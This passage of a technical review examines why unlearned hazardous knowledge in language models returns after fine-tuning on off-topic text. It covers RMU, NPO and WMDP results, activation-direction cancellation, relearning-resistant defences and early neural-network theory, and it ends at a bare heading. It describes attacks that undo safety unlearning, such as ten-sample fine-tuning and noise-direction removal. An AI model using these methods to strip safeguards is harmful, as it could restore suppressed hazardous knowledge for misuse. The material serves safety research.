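# Recovered or Newly Learned: Judging Knowledge Gains from Uninformative Training Data

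## Two explanations for a gain from uninformative training

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, sometimes improves at a subject after training on unrelated material. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) took a model from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and trained it on ten text samples from outside that subject. Its score on a test of the knowledge rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before the removal attempt. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model by rewarding its answers at random. Its accuracy on competition problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

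An uninformative signal is training data or rewards whose visible content has no bearing on the knowledge under test, such as ten off-topic texts or a run of random rewards. A gain from such a signal has two possible explanations. In reactivation, which much of the literature calls elicitation, training makes usable something the model already stored. In transmission, training adds knowledge or behaviour the model did not have. A single gain can mix the two, so the practical question is often how much each contributed.

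A higher score does not show whether a model recovered knowledge or newly learned it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) call these processes eliciting and teaching, and point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that both can raise accuracy from the same low starting score. The type of training does not distinguish them either. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) object to the habit of treating imitation of examples as elicitation and training by reward as discovery. They base the distinction on "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and optimisation. Training elicits a capability when it makes those behaviours more likely and creates one when it enlarges the set.

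The distinction between eliciting and creating knowledge is similar to the one between reactivation and transmission, but not identical. A model can contain knowledge that no realistic amount of sampling would bring out, and whether ten training samples "elicit" or "create" that knowledge then depends on how much training the budget allows. Whether a gain is reactivation or transmission depends on what the model contained beforehand, which is harder to observe but does not change with the budget.

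### How knowledge gets into a model, and how developers try to keep it out

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. They hold whatever the model can state without looking it up. Pretraining sets most of them. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and adjust the weights so that it predicts text better. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. It is usually called benign fine-tuning when that dataset is ordinary material with no hazardous content, such as a company's own documents.

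Developers can try to keep a subject out of a model by filtering data before pretraining or by unlearning afterward. In data filtering, they delete documents on the subject and train a model from scratch on the rest, which produces a filtered model. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. It uses a forget set of text containing the knowledge to remove and a retain set of text containing the knowledge to keep. For hazardous biology, the forget set might cover enhanced pandemic pathogens and the retain set might cover general biology.

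In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned high rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and sets the reward. Shao and colleagues used this set-up but assigned the rewards at random instead of basing them on the program's check.

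Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. One side effect is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They prompted a teacher to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes picked up the trait. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

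### Three states behind one low score

A model may fail a test of some subject for any of three reasons. It may have usable knowledge of the subject, but the prompt may be poor. It may have the knowledge in a suppressed form that no ordinary prompt brings out (latent knowledge). Or it may lack the knowledge.

Poor prompting accounts for many failures. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. For example, a model might correctly say where the band Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, yet without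 intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33%. Letting models reason before answering, with no change to their weights, recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

Recovering suppressed knowledge takes more than rewording the question. Łucki and colleagues tested an unlearned model on four-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 29.9%, even though they took its most probable option as its answer and ignored any refusal. When they cancelled certain patterns in the model's internal activity as it ran, without changing its weights, the score rose to 64.7%. The weights are the only plausible source of the answers, so the unlearning had blocked access to the knowledge without removing it.

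Models pretrained on filtered data are the clearest cases of absent knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models on data without the relevant biology. Further training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, did not change these models' biology scores. The same training quickly undid the effect of a suppression method that the team had applied to a model trained on unfiltered data.

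Two models with the same starting score can be in very different conditions. In *Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of the openly released model OLMo, which are copies saved at different points in training. Both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. This does not prove that the better checkpoint already had the skill, since it may only have been readier to learn.

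The word "knowledge" is also harder to apply to arithmetic. A model can rarely work out a fact about a virus from the question alone, so it has to get that fact from somewhere else. But a well-posed mathematics problem determines its answer. Mao and colleagues write this as H(Y | X) = 0, meaning that no uncertainty remains about the answer Y given the problem X. In mathematics, then, missing knowledge means lacking a working procedure for computing Y from X, and a model could in principle build one through practice and feedback without learning any new facts.

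### What the student had and what the signal carries

Two questions sort the known cases. Did the student already have the knowledge, and does the training signal carry it?

| | Signal does not carry the knowledge | Signal carries the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Student already had it | An unlearned model trains on ten retain-set samples and its biology score goes from 29.9% to 61.6% (Łucki and colleagues). Reactivation. | The same unlearned model trains on five forget-set samples and reaches 62.4% (Łucki and colleagues). Mostly reactivation, perhaps with some transmission. |
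| Student lacked it | A filtered model trains on WikiText and its biology score does not change (O'Brien and colleagues). Neither. | A student trains on number sequences from a cat-loving teacher and sometimes comes to favour cats (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). Transmission. |

The top row shows why relevant training data do not by themselves prove transmission. Five documents on hazardous biology could teach a few facts, but hardly enough to answer hundreds of varied questions. Training on ten retain-set samples, which lacked the relevant content, produced nearly all of the same gain. The five documents did better by 0.8 percentage points, or about ten questions on a test of 1,273.

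The cat-loving teacher raises a different difficulty, because its number sequences look as random as coin tosses to a reader but are not. The teacher's weights and prompt shape which numbers it tends to produce, so the numbers carry statistical traces of the teacher even though no single number means anything. A useful test of whether a signal carries some knowledge is whether the signal would have been different if the knowledge had been different. If the teacher's prompt had named owls instead of cats, the distribution of numbers would have shifted. Rewards drawn by coin toss would be the same whatever the right answers were, and Mao and colleagues prove that such rewards contain no information about correctness. Most Wikipedia articles would also read the same if the facts about a particular virus were different.

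This dependence is formally called mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Łucki and colleagues chose their retain-set and WikiText samples because these have very little mutual information with the unlearned material. Whether data counts as uninformative is partly a matter of degree, since general biology is not wholly independent of hazardous biology.

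### The two benchmarks and the recovered fraction

WMDP-Bio is the biology part of a public benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built as a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge and described in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 1,273 four-choice questions written by academics and technical consultants, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, but leave out the dangerous details. One asks which viral vector delivers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which also matters for gene therapy. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. The inference from a low score fails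 for an unlearned model. Middling scores also need care, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%.

MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, which *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* introduced in 2021. The full dataset has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a final answer that a program can check by exact match. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used 4,500 of the dataset's test problems for training and kept the remaining 500 for evaluation. Each problem counts for 0.2 percentage points, so the 21.4-point gain from random rewards amounts to about 107 more problems solved.

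For knowledge that a model once had and then lost, the useful measure is the recovered fraction:

recovered fraction = (score after training − score before training) ÷ (original model's score − score before training)

For ten retain-set samples, this is (61.6 − 29.9) ÷ (64.4 − 29.9), or 31.7 ÷ 34.5, which is about 0.92. A value of 0 means none of the lost score returned, and 1 means all of it did. When unlearning barely lowered the score, the divisor is small and a few lucky answers can change the result substantially. Łucki and colleagues concentrated on biology because the gap between the original and unlearned models was much smaller in cybersecurity, which made those results volatile.

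The fraction measures how much of the score returned, not how it returned. A model that relearned everything from a textbook would also reach 1. The fraction also does not apply directly to the random-reward result, because there was no earlier, better model to return to. Dividing 21.4 by 29.1 shows that random rewards gave about 74% of the gain from correct ones, but this ratio compares two kinds of training and does not measure recovery.

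### Why the explanation matters

Organisations routinely fine-tune models on their own documents. If that is enough to undo a safeguard, they may restore suppressed hazardous knowledge without intending to or noticing, and anyone who wants to restore it can do so without hazardous training material. The risk is greatest for models with openly released weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

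If a model lacks some knowledge, anyone who wants to add it has to find relevant text and train the model on enough of it. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. Donoway and colleagues make the general point that the information barrier is higher and more predictable when a capability has to be taught. Still, the absence of knowledge from the weights offers limited protection, because the same filtered models could use hazardous information well when it was included in the prompt.

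The explanation also affects what researchers conclude about a training method. If random rewards can raise a score this much, a gain from a new reward scheme may have little to do with the scheme. Shao and colleagues warn that Qwen models, which include the mathematics model they used, can show large gains without any improvement in capability.

### The order of the tests

An investigator should start with the tests that take the least work. Before asking where a gain came from, they should check that the score reflects the knowledge at all, since the model may have learned the answer format or found a shortcut through the multiple-choice options, or the test questions may have appeared in its pretraining data. They should then estimate how much the model could have learned from the training signal. If the gain is far larger than that, most of the knowledge must have been in the model already.

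The next step is to run experiments with a known answer. Researchers can withhold some facts from the training data and see whether those improve too, or hide an ability in a model and check that their method finds it. The most direct test is a never-exposed control, a comparable model that never learned the knowledge and receives the same further training. It can also be the most expensive test, because a good control may have to be pretrained from scratch. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models was trained on 550 billion tokens. When another model produced the training data, researchers also have to look for traces of that model in outputs that seem unrelated to the subject.

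## Restoring unlearned knowledge by training on unrelated text

The model whose biology score rose from 29.9% to 61.6% after training on ten off-topic samples had first been treated with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan and colleagues introduced RMU in the paper that presented WMDP, and later papers use it as a baseline. RMU changes a model's internal activations on hazardous text and leaves most of the weights unchanged.

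### How RMU works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activation, and passes the list to the next layer. RMU picks a layer near the start of the stack and trains the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over forget-set tokens + α × average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over retain-set tokens

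M(t) is the activation of token t at the chosen layer, and M₀(t) is the original model's activation for the same token. The unit vector u points in a random direction that the developer draws once and keeps fixed, and the number c scales it up. The first term shrinks as activations on hazardous text approach the same large, meaningless vector, whatever the text is about. The second term is small when activations on other text stay close to the original model's, and α sets this term's weight.

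Li, Pan and colleagues released an RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion weights. The "other text" in its training was WikiText. Only layers 5, 6 and 7 of its 32 layers differ from the original. The later layers have the same weights as before, so any knowledge stored in them is still there.

In practice, RMU works like a switch. Łucki and colleagues followed one test question through the model token by token and found that the noise began at "vir" in "virulence". The activations of nearly all later tokens pointed in almost the same direction. Keywords trigger the switch even in harmless questions. When asked how to protect against bacteria, the model starts with sensible advice about washing hands, misspells "sanitizer", and soon produces gibberish.

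### Cancelling the noise

If the random vector is the main reason the RMU model fails on hazardous questions, then cancelling it should restore the knowledge without any training. To find the vector's direction, one can run hazardous prompts through the original model and the RMU model and take the difference between their average activations. Removing the part of the RMU model's activations that lies along that direction as the model runs closes about 71% of the gap between the two models on WMDP-Bio and about 45% on WMDP-Cyber, the benchmark's cybersecurity part. The model also writes coherent sentences again, although its answers still differ from the original's. For example, when asked to name a well-documented mutation, it replied that none was known.

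One explanation for the incomplete recovery is that RMU destroyed some knowledge. It trains neurons that respond to hazardous text to output noise, and whatever those neurons used to contribute may be gone. Preliminary experiments on this idea were inconclusive. The evidence favours another explanation, that a single direction describes the noise too crudely. Łucki and colleagues restored the full biology score by cancelling a separate direction at each layer. The same method raised the cybersecurity score from 27.7% to 41.6%, compared with 42.6% originally, which is a recovered fraction of 13.9 ÷ 14.9, or about 0.93. Most of the knowledge that had seemed deleted was therefore still there. The share that one method fails to recover is only an upper limit on what unlearning removed, since a better method may recover more.

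Both procedures compare the RMU model with the original model, and an outsider may not have the original. Łucki and colleagues also found directions without it by comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous prompts with those on harmless text. They still reached 52.5 to 54.6% on biology.

### Fine-tuning on ten samples

Fine-tuning requires no access to the original model and no knowledge of how the unlearning worked. Łucki and colleagues tried it on three altered versions of Zephyr-7B: the public RMU model and two they trained themselves.

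One of these used negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to give the answers in the forget set a lower probability. Its forget loss is (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a setting. Once p is far below p₀, the loss is close to zero and training barely lowers p further. This makes NPO more stable than gradient ascent, a simpler method that reverses ordinary training and keeps lowering p however small it gets. Łucki and colleagues' version also rewards correct answers on the retain set, because the plain version badly damaged the model.

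The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary safety-training method that served as a baseline. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. For hazardous questions, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected response was the correct answer.

They then fine-tuned each model on 5 to 1,000 samples from the forget set, the retain set or WikiText. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They trained on one sample at a time, went through the data three times and cut each sample off at 1,024 tokens. Ten samples therefore meant 30 updates on at most about 10,000 tokens of text.

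| WMDP-Bio score (%) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| After unlearning or safety training | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After ten retain-set samples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Recovered fraction | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| After five forget-set samples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Recovered fraction | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

For NPO with ten retain-set samples, for example, the recovered fraction is (52.7 − 29.5) ÷ (64.4 − 29.5), or about 66%. For DPO it is 29.1 ÷ 36.5, or about 80%. The same training lowered the models' scores by less than two points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three models recovered fully.

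NPO resisted recovery best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of "deep unlearning" in it. But it also damaged the model more than RMU, the other unlearning method. The NPO model scored 52.1% on MMLU, compared with 57.1% for RMU and 58.1% for the original, so some of its resistance may just be general impairment.

In the NPO column, ten samples of general biology restored more than five samples of hazardous biology did (52.7% against 47.4%). If the gain came from facts in the training text, the hazardous samples should have had the advantage. The unequal sample counts make the comparison imperfect, but it suggests that the amount of training mattered more than the content.

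### How unrelated is general biology?

The retain set shares no documents with the forget set, but its papers are still about biology. A paper on gene therapy could easily mention the viral vectors that a WMDP question is about.

Such overlaps can't explain the RMU model's gain, since each of the ten samples would have had to supply about 40 correct answers. But the samples resembled the tested material in other ways. For the RMU model, Łucki and colleagues presented each retain-set text as the reply to a request for a research article in biology, and they used the same request for forget-set texts. For the NPO and DPO models, they turned the texts into four-choice questions, the format of both WMDP and the data that had suppressed the knowledge. These similarities don't teach the model facts about pathogens, but they may well help it recover suppressed ones.

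WikiText is a cleaner choice because its articles have no particular connection with biology. The paper shows the WikiText results only as curves, without the numbers needed to calculate a recovered fraction. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment gives some independent support, since training on WikiText quickly undid the suppression method they tested. However, for the NPO and DPO models, Łucki and colleagues converted WikiText into four-choice questions too, so it was not completely unrelated.

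Other researchers have since adopted the design. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses ten forget-set examples or 1,000 retain-set examples to check whether toxic behaviour returns after a model has unlearned it.

### Training on loosely related public text

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used training text that was closer to the test. The researchers picked 15 WMDP questions that a model could no longer answer, found public articles on the same topics, and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background. A second automated pass removed any paragraph that contained a true answer. They then tested the retrained models on 70 biology and cybersecurity questions, so at least 55 of these had no background text of their own. The models answered without seeing the answer options, and GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to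 10.

The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. With LoRA unlearning, gradient ascent lowered this to 1.67 and retraining raised it to 5.2, recovering 3.53 of the 4.25 points lost, a fraction of 0.83. NPO lowered the score to 1 and retraining raised it to 5.08, which is also a recovered fraction of 0.83. These scores are weaker evidence than multiple-choice accuracy. GPT-4 judged how well a reply addressed the question, and many replies from the unlearned models were only repeated fragments of words, so part of the rise must come from the return of readable sentences.

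With RMU, the result depended almost entirely on the measure. Hu and colleagues obtained these figures for Zephyr-7B:

| | Multiple-choice accuracy | Recovered fraction | Written-answer score | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | | 5.92 | |
| After RMU | 30.9% | | 1.89 | |
| After retraining | 48.1% | 0.83 | 2.24 | 0.09 |
| Corrupted layer set to zero, then retraining | 40.3% | 0.45 | 4.84 | 0.73 |

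Retraining alone restored most of the multiple-choice score, but the model still mostly repeated a single token when it had to write an answer. Wiping the layer that RMU had corrupted and then retraining gave better written answers but a lower multiple-choice score, presumably because the wiped layer had held something useful as well as the noise. Anyone who ran only the written test on the model retrained without wiping would have concluded that RMU withstood the attack.

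They also varied how closely the text was related to the test, this time on a model unlearned by gradient ascent. The model scored 24.67% on multiple-choice questions with no retraining and 25.05% after training on gibberish. Training on the English background text raised its score to 47.79%, and training on similar background text in German raised it to 43.76%. The German text therefore produced about 83% of the English gain (19.1 versus 23.1 percentage points), even though it shared little wording with the English questions beyond names and technical terms.

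### Grading the data by relatedness

The table orders the training texts from the most closely related to the least.

| Training text | Relation to the tested knowledge | Multiple-choice result |
|---|---|---|
| Five forget-set samples (Łucki and colleagues) | The hazardous subject itself | RMU model: 29.9% to 62.4% |
| English background on selected questions (Hu and colleagues) | Same narrow topics, answers removed | Gradient-ascent model: 24.7% to 47.8% |
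| German background text (Hu and colleagues) | Same narrow topics, another language | Gradient-ascent model: 24.7% to 43.8% |
| Ten retain-set samples (Łucki and colleagues) | Same broad field | RMU model: 29.9% to 61.6% |
| WikiText (O'Brien and colleagues) | No particular relation | Suppression quickly undone |
| Gibberish (Hu and colleagues) | None | Gradient-ascent model: 24.7% to 25.1% |

General biology text restored more knowledge in the RMU model than tailored background text did in the gradient-ascent model, so recovery does not fall steadily down the table. The unlearning method and the amount of training probably matter at least as much as relatedness. Only the three rows from Hu and colleagues share a set-up. In those rows, recovery differs sharply between meaningful text and gibberish, but none of them tests ordinary prose on another subject, which would have been the most informative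 case.

The lower rows are the stronger evidence of reactivation, because a model can learn less about the test from text that is less related to it. On three other tasks, Hu and colleagues checked for new learning by giving the same training text to models that had never learned the target material. Those models did no better than before. Hu and colleagues did not run this check for WMDP, where a model might plausibly learn something useful from an article on influenza.

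### Is it the topic or the wording?

Shengyuan Hu and others (2025) sorted retraining texts into three tiers of topical relevance for their BLUR benchmark and found that more relevant text restored more unlearned knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) because the tiers differed in size, so one pass through a larger set meant more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When they trained on every tier for the same number of steps and compared the best score each reached, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On a Harry Potter task, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the books.

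One paper proposes that the form of the retraining sentences matters more than their topic. Its main experiment uses TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model learned all of them, then unlearned ten of the authors, and was tested on whether retraining let it produce those authors' full names again. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about different authors, asking for their full names in the same wording as the test.

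Yoon and colleagues measured likeness of form as

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other ÷ length of the longer sentence)

The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. Training on the questions about other authors' names restored more names with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient-ascent unlearning, a few updates on these questions brought names back, while training on the same-author questions restored none.

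They argue that the names came back because unlearning had mainly suppressed the wording around them. A typical answer consists of a stock phrase ("The full name of the author is") followed by a name. Unlearning made the phrase much less likely but affected the name less, so any data that restored the phrase led the model to produce the name again. To test this, they had GPT-4o rephrase the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, which lowered their similarity to the retraining questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 unlearning steps, retraining recovered no names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, so general damage to the model does not explain the resistance.

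The finding is convincing for TOFU, where questions and answers follow rigid templates, but less so for WMDP. The three BLUR tiers for WMDP have similarity scores from 0.18 to 0.22, and filler text scores 0.18 against Harry Potter questions, so all of these values may be close to the minimum for any two passages in the same alphabet. Hu and colleagues' result with German text is also hard to explain by wording alone. Topic and form may both contribute, and their relative importance may depend on how uniform the forget set is.

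TOFU also differs from WMDP in how the model learned the knowledge. Researchers fine-tune the model on facts about TOFU's invented authors shortly before trying to remove them, whereas WMDP's hazardous biology comes from pretraining. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of recovery from harmless data, but only for knowledge learned through fine-tuning.

### Unlearning methods that resist

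Several methods from 2026 resist recovery of unlearned knowledge much better than RMU, although most of the tests use related text. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a defence called BECON to NPO and retrains on samples from the forget set. After retraining on 60 samples, the plain NPO version of Zephyr-7B rose to 63% on WMDP-Bio, about the original model's level, while the defended version reached only 36%.

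*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) retrains on 80% of the facts in the forget set and tests on the other 20%. With its most resistant combination of methods, accuracy on a deduplicated version of WMDP-Bio rose from 22.8% to 26.4%, still about chance. The same retraining raised the accuracy of a strengthened version of RMU on cybersecurity from 28.0% to 50.5%.

A model that withstands training on hazardous text will probably also withstand training on Wikipedia. This still needs its own test, because the results for TOFU and for NPO show that more closely related text does not always restore more knowledge.

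Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, tested harmless data on TOFU and another question-answering benchmark. They point out that recovery can be low simply because a model no longer learns well from any data. Earlier defences simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and train the model to resist it. Those that also protect the model's useful abilities check them only before the simulated update, so a model that barely responds to any training could pass. Requiring the model's outputs to stay the same after the update would not help, because that would also penalise ordinary learning.

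Their method applies the same simulated update to an undefended copy and trains the defended model to match that copy on the retain set. Across twelve settings, it lowered recovery from harmless data by 9.9 points on average and raised accuracy on newly learned tasks by 3.5 points. When they did not update the copy, recovery stayed about as low, but the model learned new tasks less well than it had with no defence. The two versions would have scored about equally on a recovery test alone.

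*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a related problem with models whose general abilities were damaged by unlearning. Three such Llama-3.1-8B models gained at most 1.2 percentage points from retraining, which reflects their general collapse and is little evidence of whether the hazardous knowledge was gone. A Zephyr-7B model unlearned by gradient ascent improved because retraining partly repaired the whole model. Hu and colleagues also applied gradient ascent to Zephyr-7B, and some of their recovery may be repair of this kind. Repair still counts as reactivation, since it brings back what the weights already held. If repair explains the recovery, scores on a general test such as MMLU should rise along with the biology score. Łucki and colleagues' RMU model had lost only one MMLU point, so it had almost no general damage to repair.

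## Why learning one thing can restore another

Training on ten samples of general biology restored most of the hazardous biology knowledge that RMU had suppressed, although the samples contained few if any of the tested facts. Researchers saw a similar effect in the 1980s in networks with a few thousand weights, and explained it with geometry.

A network with two weights can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, with one weight as the horizontal coordinate and the other as the vertical. Similarly, a network with seven billion weights is a point in a seven-billion-dimensional space, and training moves that point. Suppose a network performs a task perfectly at point A, then forgets some of it by moving to point B, where it performs worse. Training on something else moves the network toward a third point, C, and the question is whether the path from B to C first brings it closer to A.

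### Relearning part of a damaged set

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski noticed that retraining a damaged network on part of what it had learned also improved its performance on the rest. Hinton and Plaut (1987) analysed the effect in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. They taught a small network 100 random pairings of ten-digit binary strings, then damaged this knowledge by training the network on five new pairings. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairings, its performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as much. Retraining on only ten also improved performance on the remaining 90.

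The pairings were random, so none helped to predict another. But the network stored each one across many weights, so retraining on some pairings pushed all the weights back toward their old values. Hinton and Plaut compare this to a camera knocked out of focus. A blurred photograph of a familiar scene shows what correction the camera needs, and the same correction sharpens every other photograph.

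They also calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network with no middle layer. If the inputs are random zeros and ones, retraining on one association improves another by 0.25 times as much as retraining on it directly would. An association left out of the retraining therefore gains 0.25 from each of 50 retrained ones. A retrained association gains 1 from itself and 0.25 from each of the other 49. The ratio between them at the start of retraining is

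(50 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 12.5 ÷ 13.25 ≈ 0.94

With ten retrained associations, it is still 2.5 ÷ 3.25, or about 0.77.

The figure of 0.25 does not depend on network size, because any two random strings of zeros and ones have many ones in the same places. If the inputs are as often negative as positive, two long random strings have almost nothing in common, and the transfer between them shrinks in inverse proportion to their length. Transfer in a large network therefore depends heavily on how much the inputs have in common.

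### Recovery from an unrelated task

Hinton and Plaut retrained on old material, but Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, found that training on a new, unrelated task can also help restore earlier learning, at least at first. The title is a joke about preparing for a French exam.

The points at distance r from A, where r is the distance between A and B, form a circle in two dimensions, a sphere in three and a hypersphere in more. Harvey and Stone assume that points inside the sphere perform better on the old task, and that training on the new task moves the network in a straight line from B toward C, which is at distance d from A. If C is inside the sphere, the network must enter the sphere to reach it. If C is outside, the path still passes through the sphere unless B is on the cap that faces C. The edge of this cap is at an angle θ from the line between A and C, where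 cos θ = r/d.

If B is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere, the chance that the path misses the inside is the cap's share of the surface:

R = ∫₀^θ sinⁿ⁻²(φ) dφ ÷ ∫₀^π sinⁿ⁻²(φ) dφ

Here n is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, R is θ/π, which is always below one half. As n grows, R falls toward zero, because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the "equator" between the side facing C and the side facing away. For a C about ten times as far from A as B is, the formula gives:

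| Number of weights | Chance that the old task improves at first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

An almost certain improvement can still be tiny. In a space of many dimensions, the directions from A to B and from A to C are nearly perpendicular, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance from A along the path. After the network has covered a fraction t of the way to C,

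distance² = (1 − t)² r² + t² d²

If d is 10r, the network is closest to A about 1% of the way along, at a distance of 0.995r. After about 2% of the way, it is farther from A than when it started. So under these assumptions, a distant new task produces a small, brief gain.

Harvey and Stone acknowledge that the assumptions are crude. Real training rarely follows a straight line. When other training causes forgetting, it does not move the network in a random direction, and the movement may be confined to far fewer dimensions than there are weights. Many settings of the weights solve the new task equally well, and training may move toward the nearest one, so C can depend on where the network starts.

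They tested the prediction on a network of the same design as Hinton and Plaut's, again with 100 random pairings. In the first experiment, they caused forgetting by training on five new pairings, then trained on five others for 50 epochs (passes through the data) while tracking the original 100. After one epoch, 241 of 380 runs (63.4%) had improved on the original pairings, but the share fell below half after the fifth. In the second experiment, they damaged the weights with a random shift of about the same size. After one epoch, 248 of 380 runs (65.3%) had improved, and the share stayed above half for all 50.

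The effect is real but much weaker than the formula predicts, since improvement should be nearly certain in a network with about 2,000 weights. It lasted longer after random damage, where the assumption about B holds. The results show only how many runs improved, not by how much, and all 380 runs in each experiment started from the same trained network. Hinton suggested another possible cause to Harvey and Stone: training on the new task may make the network's outputs less extreme, which can lower its average error without restoring any particular memory.

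### How much recovery to expect

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved how much relearning part of the old material restores the rest in a linear network, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Stone had already found the effect in volunteers who learned a scrambled keyboard and partly forgot it. Relearning some of the letters improved their memory of the others.

The proof is easy to draw for a network with two weights. The pairs of weights that give the right output for the first association form a line, L₁, and those that give the right output for the second form another line, L₂. Both outputs are right only where the lines cross. Forgetting moves the weights a random step away from the crossing, and relearning the second association moves them to the nearest point on L₂. If the inputs have length 1, the error on the first association is the squared distance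 from L₁.

Suppose that L₂ is horizontal, L₁ rises at 45 degrees, and the forgetting step has length 1:

- If the step goes straight up, the error on the first association is 0.5. Relearning the second takes the network straight back to the crossing, and the error drops to 0.
- If the step goes to the right, the network is still on L₂. Relearning changes nothing, and the error stays at 0.5.
- If the step goes along L₁, the first association is undamaged. Relearning the second pulls the network off L₁ and raises the error from 0 to 0.25.

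Averaged over all pairs of associations and all directions of forgetting, relearning one improves the other with probability 0.68.

For a network with n weights that relearns n₂ associations, the expected recovery for each association left out is

(n₂ ÷ n²) × (average squared length of an input) × (average squared length of the forgetting step)

Stone and Jupp give each input value a variance of 1, so the average squared length of an input is n. They also set the length of the forgetting step to 1. The expected recovery is then n₂/n. Under this scaling, the average error of an association before relearning is also 1, so n₂/n is the fraction of the damage that relearning repairs.

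Random damage to a network with n weights spreads over n directions, and each relearned association repairs it along one of them. A network with 100 weights that relearns 50 associations should therefore recover 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 on each of the others, and the average over 1,000 simulated runs was about 0.5. Spare weights weaken the effect, so relearning 90 associations should recover 0.9 in a network with 100 weights but only 90 ÷ 1,000 = 0.09 in a network with 1,000.

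These results require a network with at least as many weights as associations. If a network had far fewer weights and the associations all followed one smooth rule, learning some of them would teach it the rule and improve its performance on the others, even if it had never been trained on those. That improvement would be transmission, whereas Stone and Jupp's effect is reactivation because it depends on the network having learned the associations before.

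They also prove that learning new associations restores no more on average than relearning the same number of old ones, and generally restores less. The line for an old association passes through the point where the network knew everything, but the line for a new one usually doesn't. Moving to the new line repairs as much of the damage on average as moving to an old one, but it also adds a displacement that can cancel the gain.

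General biology papers and Wikipedia articles are probably closer to old material than to new for an unlearned model. The original language model could already predict such text well, so the weights that encoded the hazardous facts also worked well for this text. Training the unlearned model on it is therefore more like relearning part of a damaged set of material than like learning something new.

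### When forgetting has a direction

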